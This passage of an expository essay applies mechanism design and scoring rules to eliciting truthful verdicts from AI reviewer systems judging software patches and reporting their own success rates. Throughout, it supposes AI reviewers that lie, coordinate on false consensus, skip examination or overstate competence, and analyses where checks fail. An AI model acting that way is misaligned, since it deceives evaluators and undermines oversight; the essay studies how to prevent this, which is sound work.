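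Because the argument uses only strict dominance, it rules out unwanted mixed equilibria. It also covers reviewers who coordinate through a shared signal, since a correlated equilibrium never includes a strategy that iterated strict dominance deletes. It does not cover binding agreements. If all three reviewers could commit to calling a flawed patch sound in every report, each would get 0.98 instead of 0.01.

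### Precision, fines and length

The fine has to satisfy two conditions. It must be smaller than the incentive for a true first report, or a reviewer might falsify that report to avoid it, and larger than the most a reviewer can gain by lying at a single step. Write n for the number of reviewers, s for the stake in the lottery, g for the largest gain from a wrong verdict and K for the number of steps. Ignoring the tiny tie-breaking fines, the conditions on the fine F are

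(1 − ε)g/K < F < εs/n.

Some fine satisfies both only if K is greater than ng(1 − ε)/(εs). In the patch example, n is 3, g is 1 and s is 0.5, which gives these minimum lengths:

| Error ε | Incentive for a true first report | K must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0033 | 294 |
| 0.002 | 0.00033 | 2,994 |
| 0.0002 | 0.000033 | 29,994 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000017 | about 6 million |

Cutting the error tenfold takes about ten times as many steps. Software can easily produce even 30,000 one-word reports, but the shrinking incentives are a more serious difficulty. The gap between the fine and the temptation below it and the gap between the fine and the incentive above it add up to less than ε/6. At least one of them must be smaller than ε/12, which is about 0.0017 when ε is 0.02. A reviewer that overlooks gains of 0.002 may therefore have no effective reason to tell the truth at some stage of the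 argument, even though a lie about the patch could be worth nearly 1.

A larger stake in the lottery would help, but payments can't increase the stake because they add the same amount in both states. With the reviewers' values, the incentives for truth in the two states add up to at most 1, and splitting that maximum evenly gives 0.5 in each.

The evaluator can, however, increase precision without lengthening the chain of reports. The fine has an upper limit only because a reviewer's own first report helps set the standard for its fine. Since all three reviewers know the same fact, the evaluator can compare each reviewer with a colleague's first report instead. A reviewer's first report then has no effect on its own fine, so the evaluator can make the fine as large as it likes. With a fine of 1, which is more than any reviewer could gain from a wrong verdict, a single later report is enough,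 so this example needs a long chain only when fines are small. The first round of deletion removes false first reports, and the second removes false later reports, however small ε is.

*Virtual Implementation in Separable Bayesian Environments Using Simple Mechanisms* (Arya, Glover and Young, 1995) presents a comparable shortcut for agents with private information. Under certain separability conditions, its mechanisms need only two rounds of deletion, and the number of possible messages doesn't grow as the approximation improves.

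Even a small fine requires an outcome that hurts one agent without hurting the others. Kunimoto (2013), in *Robust Virtual Implementation with Almost Complete Information*, calls this assumption *quasi-transferability*. For each agent, there must be two lotteries such that the agent prefers the first and everyone else likes the second at least as much. Kunimoto says the assumption is by no means innocuous. It fails in the patch example without payments, because the three reviewers rank all lotteries alike, so any outcome that punishes one punishes them all. The objections in Sen and Abreu's approach still work in that case, but the fines don't. To use the finite mechanism, an evaluator must be able to reward or penalise each system separately.

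### Would anyone reason this far?

Glazer and Rosenthal (1992), in *A Note on Abreu-Matsushima Mechanisms*, objected that the result depends on an implausibly long chain of reasoning. Their example is a game in which two players each choose red or blue and want to match. In the version that later experimenters used, each player earns 480 points if both choose red, 240 if both choose blue, and nothing if they choose differently. Almost anyone would expect the players to choose red.

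Now suppose the designer wants the players to choose blue. The designer divides the game into 100 steps, each worth a hundredth of the original payoffs, and fines whoever is first to choose red, or both players if they first choose it at the same step. Any fine above 4.8 points makes blue at every step the only strategy that survives iterated dominance. In theory, a 5-point fine can therefore make each player give up 240 points, even though nobody ends up paying it. Glazer and Rosenthal suspected that real players would "abandon the logic of iterated dominance in favor of the focal point".

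Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *A response to Glazer and Rosenthal*, answered that conventional decision theory already accepts iterative reasoning. They also addressed the known paradoxes about common knowledge of rationality, which can arise when players move in turn, because a player may see a move that no rational opponent would make and then has to decide what to believe about the opponent. In this mechanism all players report simultaneously, so none of them sees another's move before reporting.

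The reply defends the consistency of the argument, but Glazer and Rosenthal also doubted whether people would follow it. To rule out a lie at step 1, a reviewer only has to expect the others to make true first reports. To rule out a lie at step 3, it has to expect them to expect everyone to be truthful at step 1, and each further step adds another layer of expectations. Neither side had data. Glazer and Rosenthal wrote that they "would hesitate to give long odds" on the mechanism's success, while Abreu and Matsushima had a "gut instinct" that it would not do badly.

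Sefton and Yavaş (1996) tested the disagreement at Pennsylvania State University in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*. In a preliminary trial of the red-and-blue game without the mechanism, people chose red 22 times out of 24. The first experiment had 90 participants in three sessions, who played the game in 4, 8 or 12 steps with a fine of 90 points. Each person played one practice round and 14 rounds for money, with a new opponent every time. With a fine of 90, the theory predicts blue at every step when the game has 8 or 12 steps, but not when it has 4.

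The results were nearly the opposite. In the last round of the 4-step session, 29 of the 30 participants chose blue at every step. In the last seven rounds of the other two sessions, only about one sequence in thirty was entirely blue. Nearly everyone began with blue and switched to red once, after three or four steps, whether the game had 4, 8 or 12 steps. Participants apparently followed the argument for only about four steps. Lengthening the game strengthens the mechanism in theory, but here it led participants to choose red at a larger share of the steps.

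A second experiment, with another 90 people, used a game in which both players earn most from blue but red is the safer choice. With a fine of 160 points, the theory again predicts blue throughout for 8 and 12 steps but not for 4. This time the extra steps had a mixed effect. Participants chose blue throughout in 43 percent of sequences in the 4-step session and 38 percent in the 12-step session. In the 8-step session, 11 of the 30 participants chose blue throughout in the first round, but none did in the last. The mechanism seems to work better when it leads people towards an outcome they want, but it still fell well short of the prediction.

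When a patch is flawed, reviewers that prefer acceptance face the same situation as in the first experiment, because the mechanism moves them from a payoff of about 0.99 to one of 0.01. If two of them told the truth for only four of the 400 steps and then lied, the evaluator would accept the flawed patch 97 percent of the time. For agents with a fixed depth of reasoning, aiming for a smaller error can make the actual error larger. Reducing ε to 0.002, for example, would require about 3,000 steps, and if the reviewers still told the truth for only four of them, the chance of acceptance would rise to 99.7 percent.

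Participants might have done better if someone had explained the mechanism to them, as Abreu and Matsushima had suggested a designer could do. Sefton and Yavaş gave no explanation, partly because participants might have taken it as a hint about what the experimenters wanted. They also noted that an explanation helps a player only if the player believes the opponent has understood it too. An AI reviewer could work through 401 rounds of deletion quickly, but its reasoning would still depend on the assumption that the other reviewers do the same.

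Another possible remedy is to change the order of play. Glazer and Perry (1994), in *Virtual Implementation in Backwards Induction*, turned the mechanism into a game in which players move one after another, see all previous moves and reason backwards from the last step. They argued that people would find this sequential game more intuitive, and it can virtually implement everything the original mechanism can.

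Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, compared the simultaneous and sequential versions in a game of ten steps, with a fine two and a half times the theoretical minimum. Over all the paid rounds, 15 percent of the simultaneous games and 10 percent of the sequential ones reached the predicted outcome. Practice helped in both versions. In the simultaneous version, the share rose from none of the 43 games in the first paid round to 30 percent in the last. But groups differed widely. In the last seven rounds, no games reached the predicted outcome in two of the five simultaneous sessions, while 59 percent did in another.

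People did manage the first round of deletion, since 95 percent of the strategies they submitted in the simultaneous version were undominated. Katok and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people mostly played the equilibrium of games that take one or two rounds to solve, but did so much less often when a third was needed. So if the evaluator can use a large fine, the two-round version looks much safer than the 401-round one.

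### Removing the last 2 percent

The evaluator in the 400-step mechanism must actually run its lottery, so it revises 2 percent of sound patches and rejects 2 percent of flawed ones. Abreu and Matsushima (1994), in *Exact Implementation*, showed how to avoid these errors. With three or more agents who all know the state, a finite mechanism with arbitrarily small fines can implement any social choice function exactly. Agents must be willing to delete *weakly dominated* strategies, the kind Jackson's agents avoid, as well as strictly dominated ones. The order of deletion does not affect the result.

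For the patch, the evaluator can run the lottery only when the later reports differ. It must also use a colleague's first report as the standard for each reviewer's fine. Suppose it then runs the lottery with probability 0.001, keeps the 400 steps and sets the main fine at 0.004. A false first report never helps the reviewer who makes it and hurts that reviewer whenever the lottery runs, so the first round of deletion removes it. The remaining rounds work as before, because 0.004 is more than a reviewer can gain by changing the verdict at one step and starting or stopping the lottery. When everybody tells the truth, the later reports all agree, so the lottery never runs and the evaluator accepts every sound patch and revises every flawed one.

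No mechanism can exactly implement this aim in Nash equilibrium, and the new mechanism is no exception. Suppose all three reviewers call a sound patch flawed in every report. The evaluator revises it, which is worth 0.5 to each of them. If a reviewer changes only its first report, nothing changes, because there is no lottery. If it changes a later report, it pays a fine and may cause a rejection, since its colleagues' first reports are still "flawed". The false consensus is therefore a Nash equilibrium. As Maskin and Sjostrom note, a mechanism that implements a non-monotonic aim in undominated Nash equilibrium must have bad equilibria of this kind, in which agents use dominated strategies.

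To rule out agreement on a lie, the evaluator must assume that a reviewer tells the truth in its first report even when it expects that report to have no effect. A reviewer has a reason to do so if it sees some chance that the later reports will disagree, but not if it is certain that the others will agree on a lie. The virtual mechanism runs the lottery 2 percent of the time whatever the reviewers report, so even a reviewer who is certain of this expects to lose 0.0033 by lying in its first report.

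## Do the guarantees survive uncertainty among the agents?

So far, all three reviewers have known whether the patch is sound, and each has known what the others want. Suppose now that only one of them has examined the patch, and the other two don't know whether it is sound. If the informed reviewer lies, the evaluator can't detect the lie by comparing reports, so it has to remove the incentive to lie.

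Economists call this requirement *incentive compatibility*. Write θ_i for agent i's *type*, meaning its private information, and q(θ_−i) for the probability it gives to the others having types θ_−i. A social choice function f, which here includes any payments, is incentive compatible if, for every true type θ_i and every false claim θ_i′,

Σ q(θ_−i)·u_i(f(θ_i, θ_−i), θ) ≥ Σ q(θ_−i)·u_i(f(θ_i′, θ_−i), θ).

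The condition is that an agent who expects the others to be truthful does at least as well by being truthful too. No mechanism can avoid it, because an agent can always send the message that another type would send. Allowing a small error doesn't remove the condition. *Robust virtual implementation* (Artemov, Kunimoto and Serrano, 2013) shows that if a mechanism always comes within ε of f, an agent's gain from posing as another type under f is at most a fixed multiple of ε. Virtual implementation needs such a mechanism for every ε above zero, so the gain can't be positive.

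This rules out the aim of accepting sound patches and revising flawed ones when only one reviewer is informed. Suppose the evaluator pays the reviewer d for reporting "flawed". If the patch is sound, the reviewer gets 1 for telling the truth and 0.5 + d for lying, so honesty requires d to be at most 0.5. If the patch is flawed, the reviewer gets d for telling the truth and 1 for lying, so honesty requires d to be at least 1. Randomising the verdict relaxes these limits, but only when the error rate for sound or flawed patches is at least one third. With three informed reviewers, the evaluator could make the error as small as it liked. The accept-or-reject rule still works with one informed reviewer, for any d between 0.5 and 1.

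### Types that behave alike

Incentive compatibility makes truth-telling an equilibrium, but not necessarily the only one. To exclude the others, the evaluator needs types that deserve different treatment to behave differently. Suppose reviewers care only about money, receive a flat fee and have statistically independent findings. Lying gains them nothing, so incentive compatibility holds. But a reviewer that has found a flaw wants and believes the same things as one that has found none, so both might behave the same way in equilibrium.

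Abreu and Matsushima addressed this problem in a second 1992 paper, on incomplete information. *Robust virtual implementation* (Bergemann and Morris, 2009) describes their *measurability* condition as a process that sorts types in rounds. The first round separates types of an agent that rank lotteries differently. The second separates types that rank them differently once outcomes can depend on what the first round revealed about the other agents, and so on. The function f is measurable if it treats any two types of an agent the same when no round separates them.

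For example, reviewer 2 may prefer revision to rejection only when it thinks the patch is sound, so its choice between the two reveals its type in the first round. Reviewer 1 may care only about money but have a test result that helps it predict reviewer 2's finding. The evaluator can then offer reviewer 1 a bet on reviewer 2's choice, and the test result determines which side reviewer 1 takes.

Abreu and Matsushima proved that, given small transfers between agents, finite mechanisms can achieve virtual implementation under iterated strict dominance if and only if incentive compatibility and measurability hold. Measurability usually holds, but in 2001 Serrano and Vohra constructed an economic example in which it fails for every nontrivial incentive-compatible function that participants would voluntarily accept. The types in their example have identical preferences, so preferences cannot be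 used to tell them apart. In 2005 they argued that such cases are rare. With at least three outcomes, almost all environments satisfy *type diversity*, which means that each agent's types already rank lotteries differently in the first round.

Serrano and Vohra also found a weaker condition, virtual monotonicity, which can replace measurability if the evaluator requires only that every Bayesian equilibrium be good. But Artemov, Kunimoto and Serrano (2007), in *Robust Virtual Implementation with Incomplete Information*, point out that using the weaker condition instead requires integer games or similar devices. An evaluator restricted to finite mechanisms still needs measurability.

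### Strong interdependence

To design reviewer 1's bet, the evaluator must know how each test result affects the reviewer's beliefs. The theory also assumes that the agents know one another's possible beliefs, their beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. Robert Wilson argued in 1987 that game theory would progress by weakening such assumptions.

Bergemann and Morris drop assumptions about the agents' beliefs altogether. In *robust virtual implementation*, a single mechanism must come within ε of the desired outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the agents believe about one another. This requires *ex post* incentive compatibility, which means that an agent must not gain by lying when the others report truthfully, even if it knows their types.

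The second condition, *robust measurability*, requires f to treat two types alike unless they are *strategically distinguishable*, meaning that some finite mechanism leaves them with no rationalizable message in common. A message is *rationalizable* for a type if it survives the repeated deletion of messages that are not a best reply to any belief about the others' types and their remaining messages. Bergemann and Morris prove that ex post incentive compatibility and robust measurability are necessary, and that they are sufficient if the evaluator can reward each agent without benefiting the others.

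The main example is an auction. Suppose two AI agents are bidding for a dataset. Each has inspected a different half and rated it between 0 and 1, with agent 1's rating written θ₁ and agent 2's θ₂. The dataset is worth θ₁ + γθ₂ to agent 1 and θ₂ + γθ₁ to agent 2, where γ is the weight each gives the other's rating.

When γ is 1, no finite mechanism can distinguish a rating of 0 from a rating of 1. An agent that rated its half 0 and is sure the other half was rated 1 values the dataset at 1, as does an agent that rated its half 1 and is sure the other half was rated 0. In any finite game, if these two types of agent 1 expect the same message from agent 2, they share a best reply because they value the dataset equally. By the same argument, both types of agent 2 share a best reply to that message. So at every round of deletion some message survives for both types of each agent, and because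 there are finitely many messages, some message survives for both types at the end.

The same happens for any γ above 1. When γ is below 1, the mechanism can separate all ratings, and after k rounds it has separated those more than γᵏ apart. Separating ratings that differ by 0.1 takes 4 rounds when γ is 0.5 and 22 when γ is 0.9. Each round relies on the previous one, as in the 400-step mechanism.

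With n agents, the threshold for γ falls to 1/(n − 1), so each of eleven bidders must give any other bidder's rating less than a tenth of the weight of their own. At or above the threshold, the evaluator can robustly implement only a constant outcome. As long as γ is at most 1, suitable prices can still make truth-telling an ex post equilibrium of a rule that gives the dataset to whoever values it most, but once γ reaches the threshold, the evaluator can't rule out other equilibria.

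In the general mechanism, each agent chooses a lottery, then guesses the others' choices and chooses another lottery that counts only if the guess is right, and so on. Bergemann and Morris call it "complicated to describe and presumably hard to play". Below the threshold, however, the evaluator in the auction only needs to ask the agents for their ratings. The evaluator follows these reports with high probability and otherwise allocates the dataset at random.

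### Ruling out some beliefs

Artemov and colleagues assume that the evaluator can rule out some *first-order beliefs* (an agent's beliefs about the others' types) but doesn't know what agents believe about each other's beliefs. They find that robust measurability is restrictive only because of a negligible set of first-order beliefs. Once the evaluator excludes these, incentive compatibility is almost always the only remaining constraint, provided small transfers are allowed.

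In an example with three bidders, ratings are 0 or 1 and γ is 0.8, above the threshold of 0.5. A bidder that rated 0 and believes each rival rated 0 with probability q values the dataset at 1.6(1 − q). A bidder that rated 1 and believes each rival rated 0 with probability q′ values it at 1 + 1.6(1 − q′). These values are equal only when q′ − q is exactly 0.625. If the evaluator can list finitely many beliefs that the bidders might hold, almost no list will contain a pair q and q′ with that difference.

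However, a near coincidence is almost as bad in practice. If q′ − q is 0.62, the two values differ by 0.008, and the first-round incentives for truth total at most 0.008.

Requiring incentive compatibility for all but a negligible set of beliefs is also as strict as requiring it ex post. The auction can meet this requirement by charging the winner what the dataset would be worth to the winner if its own rating were 0. But Jehiel and colleagues showed in 2006 that in some other settings, constant functions are almost always the only ones that are ex post incentive compatible.

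### A small doubt about the state

If the agents know the state almost perfectly, an evaluator can avoid these difficulties with some mechanisms but not others. Economists have often used multi-stage mechanisms to implement aims that are not Maskin monotonic. In a simple version, reviewer 1 announces whether the patch is sound, and reviewer 2 may challenge the announcement. If challenged, reviewer 1 pays a fine and must choose between revision and rejection, which reveals what it believes. Reviewer 2 earns a reward if the choice contradicts the announcement and pays a fine otherwise. If both know the state, reviewer 2 challenges only lies, so reviewer 1 tells the truth.

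Suppose reviewer 1's examination is wrong one time in a thousand and reviewer 2's one time in a hundred, independently, and half of all patches are sound. Reviewer 2 finds a flaw, but reviewer 1 has reported "sound". If reviewer 2 expects reviewer 1 to be truthful, it concludes that reviewer 1 found the patch sound. Reviewer 1 would still trust its own better examination after a challenge and choose revision, so reviewer 2 would pay the fine. Reviewer 2 doesn't challenge, so reviewer 1 can safely call flawed patches sound. Truth-telling is therefore not an equilibrium, even if both errors are a thousand times rarer.

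Moore and Repullo's multi-stage mechanisms have a unique equilibrium under complete information. According to Kunimoto's summary, Aghion, Fudenberg, Holden, Kunimoto and Tercieux proved in 2012 that there are always nearby environments with slight uncertainty where no equilibrium comes close to that one. They also proved that if any multi-stage mechanism implements a non-monotonic aim in subgame-perfect equilibrium, the usual solution concept for such games, then some nearby environment has an equilibrium far from the intended one. Chung and Ely had shown in 2003 that mechanisms relying on agents to avoid weakly dominated strategies can also acquire bad equilibria under slight uncertainty. The exact patch mechanism that runs its lottery only after a disagreement has this weakness.

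Virtual implementation is more robust to uncertainty among the agents. Kunimoto proves that, with three or more agents and the quasi-transferability assumption, a designer can virtually implement any social choice function under almost complete information, whatever the agents believe about one another's beliefs. This is possible because strict incentives still hold when agents have a small enough doubt. In the 400-step patch mechanism, the first round of deletion still works if each reviewer is more than 98 percent sure of the state. Later rounds, some of which depend on a fine of half a millionth, allow far less doubt. The two-round version with larger fines allows more doubt. If the fine is 10, a reviewer has reason to repeat its finding in the later report whenever it thinks its colleague's first report is at least 55 percent likely to match.

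### When examining the patch costs something

An AI reviewer may have to spend computing time to learn whether a patch is sound. *Robust Implementation with Costly Information* (Pei and Strulovici, 2021) studies two agents who can each learn the state at a cost. With a small probability, an agent's preferences or costs differ arbitrarily from what the evaluator expects. In the paper's leading example, the evaluator wants to convict guilty defendants and acquit innocent ones. In the simplest mechanism, the evaluator pays both agents a reward R if their reports match and nothing otherwise. If R is large enough, investigating and reporting truthfully is an equilibrium.

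A tiny chance that one agent is biased can destroy the truthfulness guarantee. Suppose that with probability η agent 1 is the defendant's friend and always reports "innocent". Agent 2 sometimes has information that makes agent 1 slightly more likely than not to be the friend, and then it also reports "innocent" because it wants to match. Even when agent 1 is unbiased, it sometimes thinks agent 2 probably has such information, so it reports "innocent" too. For a suitable pattern of information, this reasoning repeats until every type of both agents reports "innocent", however small η is.

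Pei and Strulovici stop the chain by treating the two verdicts differently. The evaluator convicts only if both agents report "guilty", and it pays them more for agreeing on "guilty" than for agreeing on "innocent". If it pays twice as much and investigation costs almost nothing, an unbiased agent who knows the defendant is guilty reports "innocent" only if it thinks the other agent is at least two-thirds likely to report "innocent" too. Each link in the chain must then be at most half as probable as the one before, so the total probability of contagion is at most about 2η. An agent biased towards conviction can't secure a conviction alone, so it has no reason to report that an innocent defendant is guilty.

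An agent that wants a conviction but finds investigation very burdensome may still report "guilty" without looking. One version of the protocol addresses this by adding a third message, which has the same effect on the verdict as "guilty" but different rewards. This message gives the agent a better option that doesn't start another chain. This version also requires one state to be more likely beforehand than any other.

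With these finite mechanisms, an evaluator can approximately implement any social choice function, provided that unexpected preferences are rare enough. But the guarantee covers only one equilibrium. Pei and Strulovici prove that if the agents don't care how the outcome relates to the state, or if learning costs too much, no mechanism can fully implement any non-constant function, even approximately, because there is always an equilibrium in which nobody investigates. They also show that if unexpected preferences don't become rare, even the one-equilibrium guarantee fails for every non-constant function.

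The patch mechanism has the same problem even when examining a patch takes little effort. Suppose half of all patches are sound and all three reviewers write "sound" in all 401 reports without looking. Examining the patch would improve only a reviewer's first report, which the evaluator uses with probability 0.02/3, so the reviewer would gain about 0.0017. If the effort of examining the patch outweighs that gain, no reviewer has a reason to look, and the evaluator accepts flawed patches 98 percent of the time.

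### Payments that remove the bad equilibria

Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, makes truth-telling the only equilibrium when agents have private information and the evaluator can make unlimited payments. He starts from a mechanism in which each agent reports only its type and strictly prefers to tell the truth if the others do. He then adds payments that average zero when the others tell the truth but eliminate every other equilibrium.

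Suppose two reviewers examine separate components, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of finding a flaw. A report of "flawed" scores 0.7 and a report of "sound" scores −0.3, so truthful reports average zero. The evaluator multiplies the two scores, pays reviewer 1 a multiple of the product and charges reviewer 2 a multiple of it. If reviewer 2 reports flaws too rarely, reviewer 1 gains by reporting fewer, which gives reviewer 2 a reason to report more. The added payments stop rewarding such changes only when both report flaws 30 percent of the time.

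A reviewer could report flaws at the correct 30 percent rate but in the wrong cases. But because the findings are independent, only the frequency of the other reviewer's reports affects a reviewer's incentives. Once that frequency is close to 30 percent, the original mechanism makes telling the truth strictly better. Whitmeyer scales the added payments by K for one agent and K² for the rest, and proves that truth-telling is the unique equilibrium for every large enough finite K. The proof is by contradiction and doesn't establish how large K must be. Even at K = 10, a reviewer facing the larger multiple would gain or lose 49 whenever both truthfully report a flaw.

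The result requires independent types, a known prior that gives every combination of types positive probability, and *private values*, meaning that an agent's preferences depend only on its own type. Agents must also be risk-neutral about money. Three reviewers who know the same fact violate independence, and the bidders with interdependent values violate the private-values condition.

### One agent and an evaluator that keeps some discretion

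With only one agent, the evaluator can't compare it with others. In *Adversarial Elicitation*, Iakovlev (2026) considers an agent whose payoff doesn't depend on the state and asks what the evaluator gets in the worst equilibrium. If the evaluator fully commits to a rule, the agent can send uninformative messages, and the evaluator does no better than with no communication. Iakovlev instead lets the evaluator commit with probability χ and otherwise choose whatever action seems best after hearing the message.

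Suppose a reviewer wants the highest safety score for its patch, between 0 and 1. With χ at one half, the evaluator commits to a score of 0 for the message "low" and 1 for "high". The reviewer will use both messages only if they are equally good for it. In the committed half, "high" scores one point more than "low", so the evaluator's discretionary score must be one point higher for "low". That can happen only if "low" always means the patch is sound and "high" always means it is flawed, so the messages reveal the state perfectly, but with their labels swapped.

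The evaluator can make only limited use of this information. The reviewer is indifferent between the messages, so the average score is 0.5 for sound and flawed patches alike. The evaluator gains only if it can vary something it cares about more than the agent does. In one of Iakovlev's examples, an auditor exploits a bank's dislike of risk. If 40 percent of banks have high standards, the best rule gives a bank that reports high standards a one-in-three chance of a perfect score and otherwise zero. A bank that reports low standards always scores 1/9. The bank values both options equally, but the auditor's expected payoff rises from 0.6 to about 0.67.

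When the agent has only two types, the evaluator's worst-case payoff can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable payoff as χ approaches 1, but at χ = 1 it drops to the no-communication level. With more types, the best guarantee generally falls short of the optimum, and under Iakovlev's assumptions a two-message mechanism is enough to attain that guarantee in the limit. He assumes away the equilibrium in which the agent always sends the same message, because none of these mechanisms can eliminate it. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an AI system that refuses to say anything informative.

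### Copies of one model and models from different developers

Copies of one AI model come closest to knowing the same facts and one another's preferences, if they all receive the same files and test results. An evaluator can also run extra copies to learn what they tend to believe, which makes it more realistic to rule out some beliefs. But random variation between runs leaves some doubt, so simultaneous virtual mechanisms seem safer than chains of announcements and challenges.

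Independence is much harder to defend for copies. If one copy overlooks a flaw, the others probably will too, which rules out Whitmeyer's construction. A copy also may not distinguish between a fine on itself and a reward for another copy. If it cares only about the total, the evaluator can't give the copies opposing incentives. Pei and Strulovici allow biases to be correlated, but a 1 percent chance that a model is biased means something different for copies, because the bias is present either in all of them, on every patch, or in none.

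Models from different developers are more likely to have separate interests and partly independent errors, although shared training data and public code limit this. Their beliefs about one another are much harder to know, so an evaluator has more reason to use the conditions of Bergemann and Morris. The evaluator can make these conditions easier to satisfy by giving every model the whole patch, since a model that has examined everything should depend less on what the others found. But each examination then takes more work, which increases the reward needed to stop the models from all skipping it.

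## What can tie an AI's reward to the truth?

The patch mechanisms worked only because the reviewers' preference between revision and rejection depended on whether the patch was sound. An AI system rewarded only for approval has no such preference. If each reviewer values acceptance at 1 and both revision and rejection at 0, whether or not the patch is sound, its preferences are *state-independent*.

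In that case, neither exact nor virtual implementation can separate the states, because each reviewer's preferences over outcomes, lotteries and payments are the same in both.

Every equilibrium for a sound patch is also an equilibrium for a flawed patch. If the evaluator accepts with probability p in such an equilibrium, it wrongly rejects sound patches with probability 1 − p and wrongly accepts flawed ones with probability p. At least one of these probabilities is one half or more, so no mechanism can guarantee a lower per-question error than a coin toss.

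Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2024) point out in *Direct implementation with evidence* that the two states have the same equilibria under any solution concept if the agents also have the same evidence in both. A truthful equilibrium is still easy to arrange when several agents know the state, for instance by fining them heavily whenever they disagree. But the same fines support an equilibrium in which all three reviewers say every patch is sound.

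To do better, the evaluator needs some consequence that depends on the truth. It can investigate some reports itself or ask for evidence that exists only in some states of the world.

### Spot checks

Suppose the evaluator can establish whether a patch is sound, but can't afford to do so every time. After the reviewer has reported, the evaluator examines the patch with probability q. Compared with telling the truth, a lie gains the reviewer g if the evaluator doesn't check and costs it F if the evaluator does. The lie doesn't pay if

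(1 − q)g − qF ≤ 0, which means q ≥ g/(g + F).

When g is 1 and the fine F is 19, the reviewer is indifferent if the evaluator checks 5 percent of patches, or about 50 in every 1,000, so the evaluator should check slightly more than that. A fine of 99 would lower this threshold to 1 percent. If the reviewer can lose only 1, the threshold rises to half of all patches.

Spot checks remove the incentive to lie, but they correct few errors. If a reviewer makes an honest mistake, or lies despite the incentives, the evaluator has only a 5 percent chance of noticing. Random selection is also a crude way to allocate 50 examinations. Debate is one way to allocate them better, because an opposing system can direct the judge to the claim it disputes.

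The formula assumes that an examination always gives the right answer. Suppose instead that it exposes a lie with probability d and wrongly contradicts a truthful report with probability a. Truthful reviewers then pay a fine of F now and then, and the required rate rises to

q ≥ g/(dg + (d − a)F).

If examinations expose 80 percent of lies and wrongly contradict 2 percent of truthful reports, the rate in the example rises only from 5 to 6.4 percent. But d may vary widely between lies. If examiners never recognise a certain kind of back door, d is zero for lies about it, and no amount of checking deters them.

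Checking all reports at the same rate can also waste checks, since a small exaggeration needs less deterrence than a large one. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies agents that report their own competence on a scale from 0 to 1 and want high grades, like students who mark their own home exams. The agents could be AI systems that each report their success rate on some class of tasks.

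If a check always reveals the true figure, the evaluator can set a cutoff γ. A system that reports γ or less gets the grade γ without a check. A system that reports a higher figure r gets r, but the evaluator checks it with probability

(r − γ)/(r + ξ)

and gives it the lowest permitted grade, −ξ, if the report is false. This is the spot-check formula with g = r − γ and F = γ + ξ. With a cutoff of 0.5 and no negative grades, the evaluator checks a report of 0.8 with probability 37.5 percent. If grades can go down to −4, 6.25 percent is enough.

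The drawback is grade inflation, because systems below the cutoff get higher grades than they deserve. Meir and colleagues consider all mechanisms that make truth-telling a dominant strategy, never grade a truthful agent below its competence, and never give a grade below the permitted minimum. They prove that for any such mechanism, some cutoff needs no more checking and causes no more inflation. On the distribution of American SAT scores, with no negative grades, checking 20 percent of students keeps average inflation below 5 percent of the grade. An evaluator that doesn't know the distribution in advance can set each of n agents' cutoffs from the others' reports, which adds at most 1/n to the average inflation.

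### Scoring a report against a result

An evaluator can often check a report only against a sample. A system that truthfully reports an 80 percent success rate may well pass 7 out of 10 tasks in a test, and a rule that punishes every discrepancy would then punish it for telling the truth. The evaluator needs a reward that tolerates chance differences but is still highest, on average, for a truthful report.

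A *proper scoring rule* provides one. It assigns a score R(x, s) to a report x and an observed result s, in such a way that an agent maximises its expected score by reporting the true average of s. In the quadratic rule,

R(x, s) = 2sx − x².

If the true average is t and the agent reports x, the expected score is 2tx − x², which equals t² − (x − t)². An error in the report therefore lowers the agent's expected score by the square of that error.

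Suppose a reviewer thinks a patch is 70 percent likely to be flawed, and s will be 1 if it is flawed and 0 if not. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.49, and reporting 0.9 gives 0.45. A more obvious rule, which scores a report as 1 minus its distance from s, is not proper. Under that rule, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.58, but reporting 1 gives 0.7, so the reviewer would exaggerate its confidence.

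Because the reward lost is the square of the error, small errors reduce the reward very little. A reviewer that ignores gains below 0.01 may be off by 10 percentage points, and to reduce that error to one point it would have to respond to gains of 0.0001.

An interest in the verdict also distorts the report. Suppose a system gains b·x from reporting x, perhaps because customers prefer systems that report high success rates. The evaluator checks with probability q and pays K times the quadratic score when it does. The system then maximises bx + qK(2tx − x²), and its best report is

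x = t + b/(2qK).

With b at 1, q at 5 percent and K at 100, the system overstates its success rate by 10 percentage points. Raising K to 1,000 reduces the error to one point. The evaluator can make the error as small as it likes by raising K further, but the error never reaches zero.

Meir and colleagues remove the distortion completely by making the probability of a check depend on the report. In their simplest version, the evaluator checks a system that reports r with probability r. An unchecked system gets the grade r + 1/4, and a checked one gets 2s − 3/4, where s is the measured result. If the system's true success rate is t, its expected grade is 1/4 + 2tr − r², which is the quadratic rule plus a constant. The system therefore does best by reporting truthfully, even though no single result can prove that it lied. However, the evaluator has to check half of all systems if their success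 rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and some grades are inflated by as much as a quarter of the scale.

All scoring rules of this kind need a result s that depends on the truth. If the evaluator never observes such a result, it can score each report against other systems' reports, which is called peer scoring.

### Knowing how many, but not which

Meir and colleagues show that an evaluator can get truthful reports in equilibrium without checking anyone if it knows exactly how competence is distributed in the group, even if it doesn't know how competent each agent is. They call this a "toy mechanism" because an evaluator is unlikely to have such knowledge in practice.

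Suppose there are six AI systems, three with a success rate of 0.5, two with 0.7 and one with 0.9. The evaluator knows how many systems have each rate, and each system reports its own. If more systems claim a rate than have it, the evaluator checks every system that claims that rate. If this is true of several rates, it checks only the systems that claim the highest of them. If it is true of none, it checks no systems.

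Every unchecked system gets its reported rate plus ε, where ε is a positive number smaller than the gap between any two possible rates. Here we can take ε = 0.1. A checked system that reported x gets

ε + (1 + 1/κ)·s·x^(1/κ) − (1/κ)·x^(1 + 1/κ),

where κ is a whole number larger than 2/ε, such as 21. This is another proper scoring rule, and it becomes the quadratic one when κ is 1. When κ is large, the grade stays close to the measured result s whatever the system claimed, with just enough dependence on the claim to make the truth the best report.

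If every system is truthful, the claims match the known counts and the evaluator checks none of them. If a 0.5 system claims 0.9 instead, there are two claims of 0.9 where there should be one, so the evaluator checks both. That system's expected grade is then 0.579, compared with 0.6 for a truthful claim.

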